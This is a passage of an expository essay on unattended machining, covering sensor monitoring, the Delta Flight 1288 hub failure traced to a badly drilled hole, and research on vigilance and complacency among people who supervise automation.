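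Fanuc, which makes robots and the controls for machine tools, went furthest. *The practical approach to an unmanned FMS operation* describes its early system, in which a robot worked with a computer-controlled machine tool. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) presents a case study of a system running unattended for 72 hours, long enough to cover a weekend.

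The company's best-known figure is 720 hours, or 30 days. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, argues that reports on this system gave too much credit to the robots and overlooked the equipment that moved material, designed by Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric. That seems plausible, because a 30-day run at one part every 15 minutes needs 2,880 blanks, and each must be delivered before a robot can load it.

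According to the trade publication Industrial Automation India, Fanuc's lines can run for up to 30 days, with people still responsible for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. The 30-day figure doesn't measure how often a line runs that long without help.

### Before the lights go off

A machine running unattended first needs enough material within its reach. Machinery Market's *Extended unmanned operation at Qualiturn* (2018) describes a subcontractor in Hertford, England, that has run unmanned night shifts since 1990. Before the day shift ends, its staff refill trolleys of workpieces, each held in its own vise. The larger trolley carries 42 workpieces, and the biggest version of the loading system takes four trolleys, so it could hold 168 workpieces, or 14 hours' work at five minutes each.

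The program also needs to have made good parts under supervision before it runs unattended. Noble estimated that over 90% of new programs for new parts contained an error, so running one for the first time unattended at night is a poor idea.

An unattended machine needs enough tools to last until morning. If a drill lasts for 40 parts and the night's work is 64, the machine needs a second drill in its magazine and a counter that triggers the change. A 30-day run of 2,880 parts would need 72 of these drills. System 24 would have kept 140 to 210 cutters available for two machines.

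On an unattended machine, metal chips can wrap around a tool, or lodge under the next part so that it sits crooked. An operator would prevent this by brushing the chips away. Williamson's machines held the work vertically or upside down to let the chips fall away, and a conveyor took them to be pressed into bales.

Finally, sensors replace some of the watching and listening:

| Sensor | How it works | What it detects | What it can miss |
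|---|---|---|---|
| Spindle load | Measures the power that the spindle motor draws | A dull tool, which usually needs more power, or a broken one, which may need almost none | A small broken drill, whose load is hard to distinguish from normal variation; a hole in the wrong place |
| Tool breakage | Touches the tip of the tool, or passes it through a light beam, between cuts | A tool that has become too short | A chipped edge on a tool of the right length |
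| Part size | Touches the machined surfaces with a probe | Tool wear, or a cutter of the wrong diameter | Any feature not measured; heat damage to the metal; an error in the machine's own position readings, which affects the cut and the measurement alike |

The first of these is a process monitor, and someone has to choose its limits. With tight limits, it will sometimes stop a good cut. Suppose that happens once in 1,000 cuts. If each part takes 10 cuts, a night of 64 parts takes 640 cuts, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 47%. Looser limits would let the machine run longer, but the monitor would miss more damaged tools.

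### When a sensor trips at 3 a.m.

Suppose a drill breaks at 3 a.m. on a machine that finishes a part every 15 minutes, and the day shift arrives at 7. What happens next depends on what the engineers set up beforehand:

- If no sensor detects the break, the machine can make 16 more bad parts. The tool that cuts the screw thread may also hit solid metal and break.
- If a sensor stops the machine, the shop scraps one part but loses the 16 it could have made by morning.
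- If the control can also set the damaged part aside, fetch a spare drill and start the next part, the shop loses one part and a few minutes.

Switching to a spare drill works only if the first drill was the problem. If the metal is too hard or the program is wrong, the spare will break too. So engineers need to limit the number of attempts, after which the machine stops or switches to a different job. The control can also send a message to someone at home, but that person may have to drive in.

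The value of recovery grows with the length of the run. Assume that a machine can't restart without a person, and that stops are equally likely at any moment while it is running. Then:

average running time = M × (1 − e^(−T/M))

Here T is the length of the unattended period and M is the average running time between stops. The table shows the result for a machine that stops every 50 hours on average, and how reliable a machine must be to use 90% of the period.

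| Unattended period | Average running time if M is 50 hours | Share of the period | M needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (one night) | 13.7 hours | 86% | 75 hours |
| 72 hours (a weekend) | 38 hours | 53% | 336 hours, or two weeks |
| 720 hours (30 days) | 50 hours | 7% | About 3,360 hours, or 20 weeks |

So a machine that works well overnight can be nearly useless for a month-long run. A line designed to run for 720 hours has to recover from most of its faults by itself or have spare machines that take over.

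When sensors miss a fault, scrap is a bigger danger than lost time. FourJaw, which sells machine-monitoring software, describes a toolmaker that bought robot-loaded grinding machines to run on evenings and weekends. On Monday mornings, its staff found piles of scrapped parts. They would rarely have been able to trace the cause, since nobody had seen the first bad part or what led up to it. The company gave up unattended running and used the machines only during the day shift. FourJaw tells the story to sell its product, but the failure is easy to believe, since a fault that starts on Friday evening can go undetected for about 60 hours.

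### Jaikumar's comparison

In 1986, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School published a comparison of 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and 60 in Japan. The figures below come from The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money*, except those on development, which come from Adler.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of part per system | 10 | 93 |
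| New products introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Share of capacity used | 52% | 84% |
| Time to get a system running | 2.5 to 3 years | 1.25 to 1.75 years |
| Work hours to get a system running | 25,000 | 6,000 |

If capacity means 24 hours a day, 84% is about 20 hours, which is more than two full shifts. Many of the Japanese systems must therefore have run at night, whether or not anyone was there.

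Jaikumar said the United States and Japan had similar machines, and he blamed American managers for the difference. At one heavy-equipment plant in the Midwest, managers discouraged workers from making changes, and the system made only eight different parts a year. At a Seiko watch plant, the 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new products instead of tending the machines.

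The machines left alone the most were those that had received the most engineering attention. When engineers prevent faults, as the operators in Wall's studies did, there are fewer reasons for someone to be there at 3 a.m. Managers are also more willing to leave a machine alone once it has proved reliable.

But the American teams spent about four times as many work hours getting each system running, and 2,500 hours per kind of part against roughly 65 in Japan. If engineering attention explains the gap, the difference must have been who did the work, what they worked on, or how much they kept improving the system after it started, not the hours spent on setup. National averages don't show whether the systems that ran alone the longest had the most engineers, so they can't settle this question.

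Several other explanations are possible:

- **Simpler systems.** In Tchijov's data, American systems were on average the most complex of those in the five main Western user countries, including Japan. They cost $11.7 million each, compared with $7.8 million in Japan. The main Japanese producers were going back to simpler designs, usually with three or four machining centers. A system with fewer parts has fewer ways to fail.
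- **Experience.** Japanese firms started earlier. More than 60% of the American systems in the data were installed after 1982, so many would have been only a few years old when Jaikumar compared them.
- **In-house knowledge.** American firms usually bought a complete system from a supplier. Many machine builders in Japan and Europe developed some of the equipment or software themselves, and so would have had people who knew how to fix it.
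- **Different work.** Aerospace firms owned many of the most expensive American systems. Some systems needed such high accuracy that inspection equipment took up more than half of the investment.
- **Training.** Adler notes that the United States employed proportionately fewer engineers than several competitors, and that its managers were less likely to have technical backgrounds.

Tchijov's study also casts doubt on part of the gap. It found that the average number of products per system was almost the same in all five countries, between 172 and 182. The two studies may both be accurate, since they covered different samples and a few systems that make hundreds of parts can raise an average a lot. Still, the often-repeated contrast between 10 parts and 93 is weaker evidence about the two countries than it seems. But Tchijov agrees with Jaikumar that Japan had an advantage in labor. Japanese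 systems reduced personnel by a factor of 6 on average, compared with 4.7 in the United States and about 2.4 in Britain and West Germany.

The famous unmanned plants are also a biased sample. Fanuc and Mazak sold the kind of equipment they used, and Mazak was already building similar factories for customers in Britain and the United States. Both companies had more expertise than an ordinary machine shop and could count part of the cost of an unmanned plant as advertising.

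### Craft skill in British systems

Between March 1984 and August 1985, Scott visited 15 British plants that were installing or using these systems. He interviewed production engineers and managers and, where he could, supervisors, operators and union representatives. By his last visits, 13 of the systems were in production.

Scott found that traditional craft skills were still needed to get flexible systems working and to operate them, though some writers had predicted that the systems would absorb the machinist's knowledge and make it obsolete. Managers had little experience of the technology, so they relied on what operators learned on the job. Nearly all managers preferred to recruit craft-trained machinists.

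Operators could often move between loading, inspection and setting tools, but managers at many plants kept control of working methods and of writing and changing programs. Scott argues that this often reduced productivity and made it harder to add new parts. One plant had planned to let its operators run the system as a self-managing group, but reversed the decision when it adopted more traditional labor policies.

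These systems were new, and new systems have more faults that take skill to solve. The need for craft skill might have fallen once the programs were proven and the common faults fixed, so Scott's evidence is strongest for the first years of a system's life. Even so, it fits the pattern at Mazak and Seiko, which ran with fewer people on the floor but had many people who understood the machines.

### How common lights-out production became

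In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Programmable Automation Technologies* that widespread computer-integrated manufacturing and virtually unmanned factories were "unlikely to arise before the turn of the century." Mazak's night shift shows that a factory floor could already run without people for part of the week, but the forecast was about factories in general, and it was right. If anything, it was too optimistic about automation, because virtually unmanned factories are still unusual more than 25 years into this century.

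Running individual machines unattended is much more common. Absolute Machine Tools' *Lights-Out Manufacturing* recommends starting with lathes with bar feeders, since these can make hundreds of parts with little intervention. They are closely related to the automatic screw machine. A vertical machining center, which makes one part at a time, needs a robot or other loader to do the same.

Other processes can run unattended for longer. *Lights out EDM machine* (2002) describes a £500,000 installation at Portway Tool and Gauge in Stourbridge, England, that cut metal with electrical sparks from a wire. It was intended to make complex tooling for up to two weeks without anyone present.

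There seems to be no reliable count of how much machining is unattended in 2025 or 2026. Mitsubishi Electric's *lights out manufacturing* cites an industry survey in which the most profitable shops differed from others in their use of robots and their ability to run lights-out. A profitable shop can more easily afford a robot, so this difference doesn't mean that unattended running made the shops profitable.

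The count would also depend on what qualifies as unattended. A lathe that finishes its last bar after everyone has left is running unattended, and so is a Fanuc line in its third week. Many firms use the method for only part of their work. For example, FANUC describes RADMOT, a Polish company with over 80 machines and 200 employees, which wanted a cell that could run unmanned around the clock. The cell had three machining centers and two robots, so its machining centers would have made up less than 4% of the company's machines.

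## A badly drilled hole that went unnoticed for seven years

On July 6, 1996, a Delta Air Lines jet had just begun its takeoff at Pensacola, Florida, when the front hub of its left engine broke apart. Pieces of the engine tore through the rear of the cabin, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998) traces the break to one hole, about half an inch wide, that Volvo Aero had drilled in Sweden in 1989.

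The toolmaker that ran its grinding machines over the weekend found its scrap on Monday morning, but nobody noticed the badly drilled hole for about seven years, although several people inspected the hub.

### A new way to drill the hub

The hub is a titanium disk that holds the engine's 34 fan blades. Long bolts attach it to the next disk through 24 holes. Each hole is nearly three inches deep, about six times its width, so chips pack easily in it during drilling, and the friction heats the metal.

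The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes Volvo's earlier drilling method in *Delta Air Lines Flight 1288, N927DA*. The drill came out of the hole every 0.2 inches so that high-pressure coolant could wash the chips away. Volvo replaced it with a computer-controlled drill with coolant channels running through it to the tip. The new drill cut the hole in one plunge while the coolant flushed out the chips.

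The old method cleared chips on schedule whether or not anyone was watching, but the new one depended on coolant reaching the tip throughout the plunge.

The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, approved the new drill on February 11, 1988, as an "insignificant change." Volvo drilled each hole to 0.480 inches, then bored and honed it to 0.5175 inches, which removed nearly 0.019 inches of metal from the wall. In Pratt & Whitney's experience, removing 0.010 inches was enough to get rid of any damage from drilling, so by that reasoning any change to the drilling was insignificant.

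FAA auditors later found that Volvo had made 12 changes to the drilling between 1984 and 1996, all classed as insignificant. Volvo had examined the metal's structure after boring and honing, but not after drilling. Pratt & Whitney's rules also called for samples cut with tools that were nearly due for sharpening, but neither company could produce evidence that any had been made.

### What happened in the hole

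The NTSB concluded that the drill broke or otherwise failed during the cut, while packed chips kept coolant from reaching part of the hole's wall. The operator would have noticed if the coolant had stopped completely, so the blockage was probably brief and local.

The surface reached at least 1,200°F. Titanium that hot absorbs oxygen from the air, which makes it hard and brittle. The damaged metal measured up to 52 on the Rockwell C hardness scale, compared with 34 to 36 for the metal around it, and it contained many small parallel cracks.

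Boring and honing then brought the hole to the right size, and its surface met Pratt & Whitney's requirements. But the damage had gone about 0.024 inches deep, so more than 0.005 inches of badly altered metal remained, with milder distortion reaching about 0.010 inches below the finished surface. If Volvo had started with a drill 0.020 inches narrower, and the damage had gone no deeper, boring and honing would have removed all of it.

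A growing fatigue crack can leave a fine line in the metal each time the load rises and falls. Investigators counted about 12,900 of these lines in a hub that had made 13,835 flights, so the crack had started growing almost as soon as the hub entered service in 1990. Pratt & Whitney had set the hub's life at 20,000 flights.

After the accident, Volvo drilled more than 300 test holes to try to reproduce the damage. It listed eight holes drilled without coolant until the drill failed. Only two of them had altered metal, and one closely resembled the accident hub. A drill could apparently fail badly without damaging the titanium, which may be one reason nobody had recognized the danger.

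### Was the new drill to blame?

The FAA blamed the new drill and treated hubs made with it as a higher risk. Volvo had stopped using it soon after making the accident hub, because it was producing holes with the wrong dimensions. But the test hole that most resembled the one in the accident hub was made with a high-speed steel drill, and the new drill was carbide. A similar hub had failed on a Pan American jet in Miami in 1982, and its damaged hole had been drilled using the older method. The NTSB therefore objected to inspecting the two groups of hubs on different schedules.

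The FAA also identified 253 hubs whose shop records mentioned problems such as burned or broken drills, chatter or wrong dimensions. Of these, 113 were made with the new drill and 140 with standard drills. The FAA had earlier counted 779 hubs made with the new drill and 2,262 made with standard ones, so about 15% of the new-drill hubs had such a note, compared with 6% of the others. The new drill probably caused more trouble, though some of these notes may concern only dimensions. The Miami failure shows that going back to the old drill would not have removed the risk.

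### The chances to catch it

| Date | Check | Result | Why the hub stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Drill operator at Volvo | Noted chatter marks in two holes | Volvo's records no longer mentioned the marks after boring and honing |
| 1989 | Etch inspector at Volvo | Noted "manufacturing marks" in the hole that later cracked | The marks matched none of six reference pictures of defects |
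| 1989 | Visual inspector at Volvo | Found nothing wrong with the surface | A sharp stylus could not detect altered metal |
| On delivery | Pratt & Whitney | Checked part numbers and looked for shipping damage | The company did not test new hubs for defects |
| January 1992 | Visual inspection at Delta | Found no crack | The crack was only about 0.1 inches deep |
| October 1995 | Dye inspection at Delta | Found no crack | The dye did not show the crack, or the inspector missed or dismissed it |

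Chatter marks are patterns that a vibrating tool leaves on metal. The NTSB doesn't say whether the operator saw them in the hole that later failed, so it is unclear whether that note was a missed warning of this fault.

The etch inspector's note was about the badly drilled hole. In the etch test, workers coat the titanium blue and then remove some of the coating with acid, which leaves altered metal a different shade. When the NTSB repeated the test on the broken hub, the damaged areas came out dark blue. It is unclear whether the inspector saw this color in 1989 or only boring marks where the rest of the wall had honing marks.

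A Volvo manager testified that the note was meant to alert the visual inspector. It seems to have done so, but that inspector checked for scratches and other irregularities in shape. FAA investigators thought the hub should have gone for a metallurgical examination instead.

### How much the inspector's note was worth

Etch inspectors had written similar notes about six other hubs in service. After the accident, Pratt & Whitney tested those hubs and cut them up, and found no cracks or altered metal, so ignoring the notes would have been right for six of the seven hubs.

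The note was still valuable. The FAA's review covered about 3,000 hubs of this type, and only one was known to have failed from drilling damage. That hub was one of seven with a note. These odds are rough, since nobody had cut up most of the other hubs and some may have had hidden damage. But giving up all seven hubs to find the bad one would have been worth it to prevent the accident.

In 1989, however, nobody at Volvo knew which kind of note mattered. The plant was scrapping about 11% of these hubs, which FAA auditors considered high. With so many rejects, an odd mark on a part that met the written standard may not have seemed important.

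### The missed crack at Delta

The hub reached Delta's dye inspection on October 27, 1995, after 12,693 flights. Workers clean the part, soak it in fluorescent dye, rinse it and apply a powder that draws dye out of any cracks. An inspector then looks for glowing lines under ultraviolet light.

By then the crack ran 0.46 inches across the rear face of the hub and 0.90 inches along the hole. At 1.36 inches in total, it was more than 13 times as long as the shortest crack the method could reliably detect. FAA reviewers put the chance of finding a crack that size above 95%.

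The NTSB could not determine why the inspection failed. Water left in the crack could have kept the dye out, and Delta's workers judged by feel whether a part was hot enough to dry properly. Someone could also have rubbed dye off the surface while turning the hub by hand. The inspector testified that he sent parts back every day because they weren't clean enough.

He may also have missed a visible crack. He could not recall ever finding one in this type of hub, and his supervisor had not heard of one at Delta. Every suspicious glow he had investigated on these hubs had been a false alarm. The NTSB thought this experience might have led him to overlook or dismiss the crack. He called the work tedious and monotonous, but he was trained and in good health, and his foreman considered him competent. He may have been complacent, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

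The hub got this inspection only because Delta had taken the engine apart. The FAA had certified the hub, based on Pratt & Whitney's engineering data, to last its full life without inspection, on the assumption that it had no defects when new. In 1990, after a titanium fan disk failed on a flight that crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, an FAA review team recommended two changes for such parts:

- An eddy-current test, which uses a magnetic field to find cracks, whenever a shop had the engine far enough apart.
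- At least two inspections below the surface, about one-third and two-thirds of the way through the part's life.

The FAA canceled the timetable after engine companies and others in the industry asked for changes in 1991, and never set a new one. Under the plan, Delta would have had to add an eddy-current test in October 1995. The two fixed inspections would have come at about 6,700 and 13,300 flights, both before the hub failed.

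If each of two inspections finds 95% of cracks, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one crack in 400. Two dye inspections in the same shop would not be independent, since the same poor drying could spoil both. An eddy-current test doesn't depend on dye entering the crack, so it would have been a better second check.

### What the accident proves

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the fracture of the hub, which resulted because Delta's inspection failed to find a detectable crack. The crack began in metal that Volvo's drilling had altered, and the damage "went undetected at the time of manufacture." The NTSB also named too few backup inspections in service as a contributing factor.

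An operator was running the drill when it damaged the part, and wrote down what looked wrong. The drill would probably have done the same damage if Volvo had run it unattended, but the shop would have had no note about chatter.

The accident shows how long a fault can go undetected when the part has the right dimensions and a good finish. It also shows that people can notice something odd without anyone finding out what it means. The formula for bad output in the first section is little help here, because the harm came from a single part. One bad hub among thousands of good ones would barely change a shop's scrap figures.

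### Stopping the drill during the cut

After the accident, Pratt & Whitney added four reference pictures for etch inspectors and began treating every change to hole drilling as significant. The FAA stopped assuming that such parts were free of defects when new and now requires repeated inspections.

The FAA and the industry also set up a rotor manufacturing project with 11 engine companies. Its current advice, revised in 2022, is the Aerospace Industries Association's *Guidelines to Minimize Manufacturing Induced Anomalies in Critical Rotating Parts* (2023). Under these guidelines, specialists in design, materials, inspection and manufacturing decide together whether a change could weaken a part. A new tool or cutting speed may count as a substantial change.

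For holes that carry enough risk, the association recommends monitors that can stop the machine during the cut. It considers warning lights and alarms generally ineffective, because operators may be running another machine, inspecting parts or preparing tools. Loom makers had dealt with the same problem by making looms that stopped when a thread broke.

Prevention matters more in titanium because later inspection is unreliable. A rubbing drill can hide damage by smearing metal over it. Iron from a steel drill can also interfere with the blue coating, and altered metal sometimes comes out light gray instead of blue. Eddy-current tests find cracks well but are generally poor at finding overheated metal that hasn't cracked.

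### Setting limits on spindle power

The overnight shops in the previous section used spindle power to detect worn or broken tools. For engine parts, the association describes a more careful way to set the limits:

1. The monitor measures the power needed to turn the spindle without cutting and subtracts it from later readings.
2. Engineers take at least three drills at random from the production supply. They run each about 25% past the point at which the shop would normally replace it.
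3. They compare the readings. If one drill behaves differently, perhaps because its shape makes it rub, they record the cause and test another.
4. They find the highest reading that any of the drills gave before its normal replacement point.
5. They set a yellow limit somewhat above that reading and a red limit higher still.

Suppose a shop replaces its drill after 24 holes, enough for one hub. The engineers would test each drill for 30 holes. The monitor reports power as a voltage. In the association's example, the yellow limit is 100 millivolts above the highest normal reading, and the red limit is 300 millivolts above it. If the highest normal reading is 700 millivolts, the yellow limit is 800 millivolts and the red limit is 1,000.

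At the yellow limit, the drill can finish the hole without harming the metal, and the operator changes the drill afterward. At the red limit, the machine pulls the drill out immediately and the operator marks the hole for examination. In both cases, the operator tells a supervisor and records what happened.

The monitor usually responds only after the power has stayed above a limit for half a second to a second, so that brief spikes don't stop the machine. A drill turning at 600 revolutions a minute makes five to ten turns in that time. The red limit therefore has to be low enough that those extra turns do no damage.

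Power monitoring works poorly when a large machine drills a small hole, because turning the gears takes much more power than cutting. For nickel alloys, the association gives the example of holes under 0.3 inches on a machine with a large gearbox and a motor above 30 horsepower. It considers titanium more difficult. Volvo's drill was 0.48 inches wide, and packed chips increase friction, so a monitor would probably have detected the jam, though perhaps not before the drill damaged the wall.

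The association also recommends monitoring other things, such as coolant flow and pressure. A flow sensor would quickly detect a failed pump, but it could miss a few chips blocking coolant from one patch of the wall.

### The operator's part

The association wants the machine's control to lock the operator's speed and feed overrides while the machine cuts a hole. Operators at GE's Lynn plant had used their overrides to get a good finish, but the case for a lock is stronger with engine hubs because engineers have tested the metal only within a certain range of speeds and feeds.

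But the association also calls operators "the eyes and ears of the process." They can hear the cut change or see that coolant is missing the tool. The association advises shops to review and document every unusual noise, mark or sign of wear, even if someone has accepted a similar one before. Under that rule, a supervisor could not have dismissed the etch inspector's note just because earlier hubs with such marks had caused no trouble.

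An operator who is too busy to answer an alarm may also be too busy to hear the sound of the cut change. The monitor can stop the machine while the operator is elsewhere, and the operator may notice problems the machine has no sensor for. The shop still needs someone with the time and knowledge to investigate what the operator reports.

### Fewer cracks, but no published count

The Aerospace Industries Association reports "a significant reduction" over the last decade in cracks and similar events caused by manufacturing done after a press has forged the hot metal into shape. It credits better manufacturing methods, including those it recommends, but does not say how many cracks there were before or after.

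The percentages it does give can't confirm the improvement. In a 2017 summary, this kind of damage caused slightly under 30% of rotor cracks and events, compared with about 25% in a 1997 summary that the FAA cites. The share could have risen while the number of cracks and events from this damage fell, if those from other causes fell faster.

I think the reduction is probably real, because engine makers changed their drilling, inspections and design assumptions after Pensacola, and all of these changes should help. But because they changed several things, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from monitors that stop the drill.

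## Experiments on people who watch reliable machines

Nobody knows whether years of sound hubs had dulled the Delta inspector's attention, because nobody measured it. Psychologists can measure attention by planting faults and counting how many a person notices. Their research began with a problem that radar operators had in the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock test

British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth studied the problem at the Royal Air Force's request.

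In Mackworth's test (1948), military personnel spent two hours watching a clock-like device that moved in single steps, and had to report its occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council study of tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly.

Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If the same holds in a factory, relieving a watcher every four hours is much too infrequent to prevent it. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

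Over a long watch, people generally detect sounds more reliably than sights, and they do better still when they can both see and hear a signal. A bell with a lamp should therefore work better than a lamp alone. People who train with frequent signals also do better later, even when signals have become rare. An inspector could train this way on a batch of parts with real cracks.

Performance does not always decline over a long watch. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Jerison had people watch three displays and found a decline from the first signal. The National Research Council chapter calls this conflict perplexing and does not resolve it. A 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider may help explain it, since performance stayed steady once several hundred practice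 trials had made the task automatic.

Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Even if that is right, an employer still needs to know how much people miss, which varies a lot from task to task.

### Missing signals or reporting fewer of them

Watchers may report fewer signals because they have become less alert or because they want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish the two, counting false alarms as well as hits.

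Suppose each movement of the pointer gives the watcher an impression of its size, and these impressions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary steps average 0 and double steps average 2. The watcher reports any movement that seems larger than a threshold:

| Watcher | Average for double steps | Threshold | Double steps reported | Ordinary steps reported by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
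| At the start | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, if more cautious | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, if less able to tell the steps apart | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |

Detections fall by the same amount in both later cases, which differ only in their false alarms. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many experiments show the cautious pattern, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. A true loss of sensitivity seems to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

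The remedies differ too. A tired watcher needs a rest, while a cautious one needs a reason to report doubtful cases.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, draws partly on Mackworth's work to make a wider argument about why automating most of a job might make the rest harder. The table lists the steps of that argument, with the evidence available in 1983 and now.

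| Step in the argument | Evidence in 1983 | Evidence now |
|---|---|---|
| Designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary set of other tasks | Experience of process plants and aircraft, with few published figures | Case histories, such as the NC operators at Lynn |
| One of these tasks is watching for rare faults, which people cannot do well for more than about half an hour | Strong, from laboratory work | Strong for many simple tasks, mixed for complex ones |
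| People stop monitoring automation properly after it has worked well for a long time | Bainbridge cited no experiment | Partial support, when people have other work to do |
| Hand skills fade without use | Studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, which did not measure fading | Experienced airline pilots kept most of theirs |
| Knowledge for diagnosing faults fades, and a watcher lacks an up-to-date picture of the process | Research on memory and on operators' thinking | Support from experiments on pilots and on a navigation task |
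| A takeover usually happens when something is wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running | Reasoning | Still mostly reasoning, but hard to dispute |

Bainbridge also explained why some obvious remedies fail. A manager can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The control system may hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. A gauge on a transfer line that adjusts for tool wear could hide a fault this way, so the machine needs a limit on how much it can correct before it stops.

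When a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator also can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, which was disobedient but would have given them practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, giving them time on a simulator. Operators also get practice from frequent alarms, so the most reliable systems, which have the fewest, may need the most spending on training. In Toby Wall's field studies, operators got practice by fixing faults as part of the job.

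### When watching competes with other work

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop noticing when automation fails. In two experiments, a total of forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand, managed the fuel, and oversaw an automatic routine that detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems.

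The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person then had to spot. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the automation alone didn't cause the misses, which appeared when people also had to attend to steering and fuel. This result doesn't fit well with Mackworth's, but the sessions were a quarter as long as his, and the malfunctions may have been easier to see than a double step.

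The constant group also included people whose routine caught few malfunctions, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a change every ten minutes gave people a reason to reconsider how much attention the routine needed, while an unchanging routine, even a poor one, gave them none.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a machine shop. Parasuraman and colleagues had only two hours in which to count misses, so they had to include far more failures than a good lathe would have in that time. A tender may also work beside the same machine for years, which might strengthen the effect or teach the tender which sounds matter.

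In response to this result, an employer could slip a few known bad parts into the batch that an inspector examines. The inspector would then see faults more often, and the machine would be no worse. This would be safer than making the automation less reliable on purpose. Bainbridge had already warned against raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

A second watcher may not solve the problem either. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people using imperfect decision aids sometimes fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and sometimes follow its wrong advice. This automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

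### Slow recovery after a failure

A person who notices a failure at once may still take a long time to deal with it:

recovery time = detection delay + time to understand the fault + time to act

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied what happens after people detect a failure in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

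People who kept more control lost much less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively working out the situation to passively receiving the answer. If they were right, someone can watch a display carefully and still not be ready to take over.

This agrees with Bainbridge's report that manual process operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

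One possible answer is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment with several intermediate divisions of work between a person and a computer, meant to keep the person involved enough to recover from failures.

A lathe that stops after a tool breaks can usually stay stopped while the operator works out what went wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. Stop motions had shut down looms automatically long before then, so a weaver who took five minutes to understand a fault lost five minutes of production on one loom.

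### What airline pilots kept and lost

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported an experiment in which trained pilots went four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory of procedures and other mental skills got significantly worse. Airline pilots who use automation, by contrast, fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers.

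Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two said they at least sometimes practiced without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practiced navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

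The pilots flew by hand reasonably well. During the arrival and approach, turning off the automation had no statistically significant effect on how well they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing. In this phase, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

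The pilots did worse when navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Four failed to start a descent after reading the required altitude on the chart and saying it aloud. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

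The researchers then gave each pilot three instrument failures, after secretly turning off the system that normally warns about them:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
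| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed each problem, so the main difficulty came after detection. With the faulty altimeter, most pilots followed the bad reading away from their assigned altitude, even though the flight director conflicted with it and a working altimeter was in view across the cockpit. With the false airspeed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who at least sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

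About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. The correlation between mind wandering and stall warnings was 0.76.

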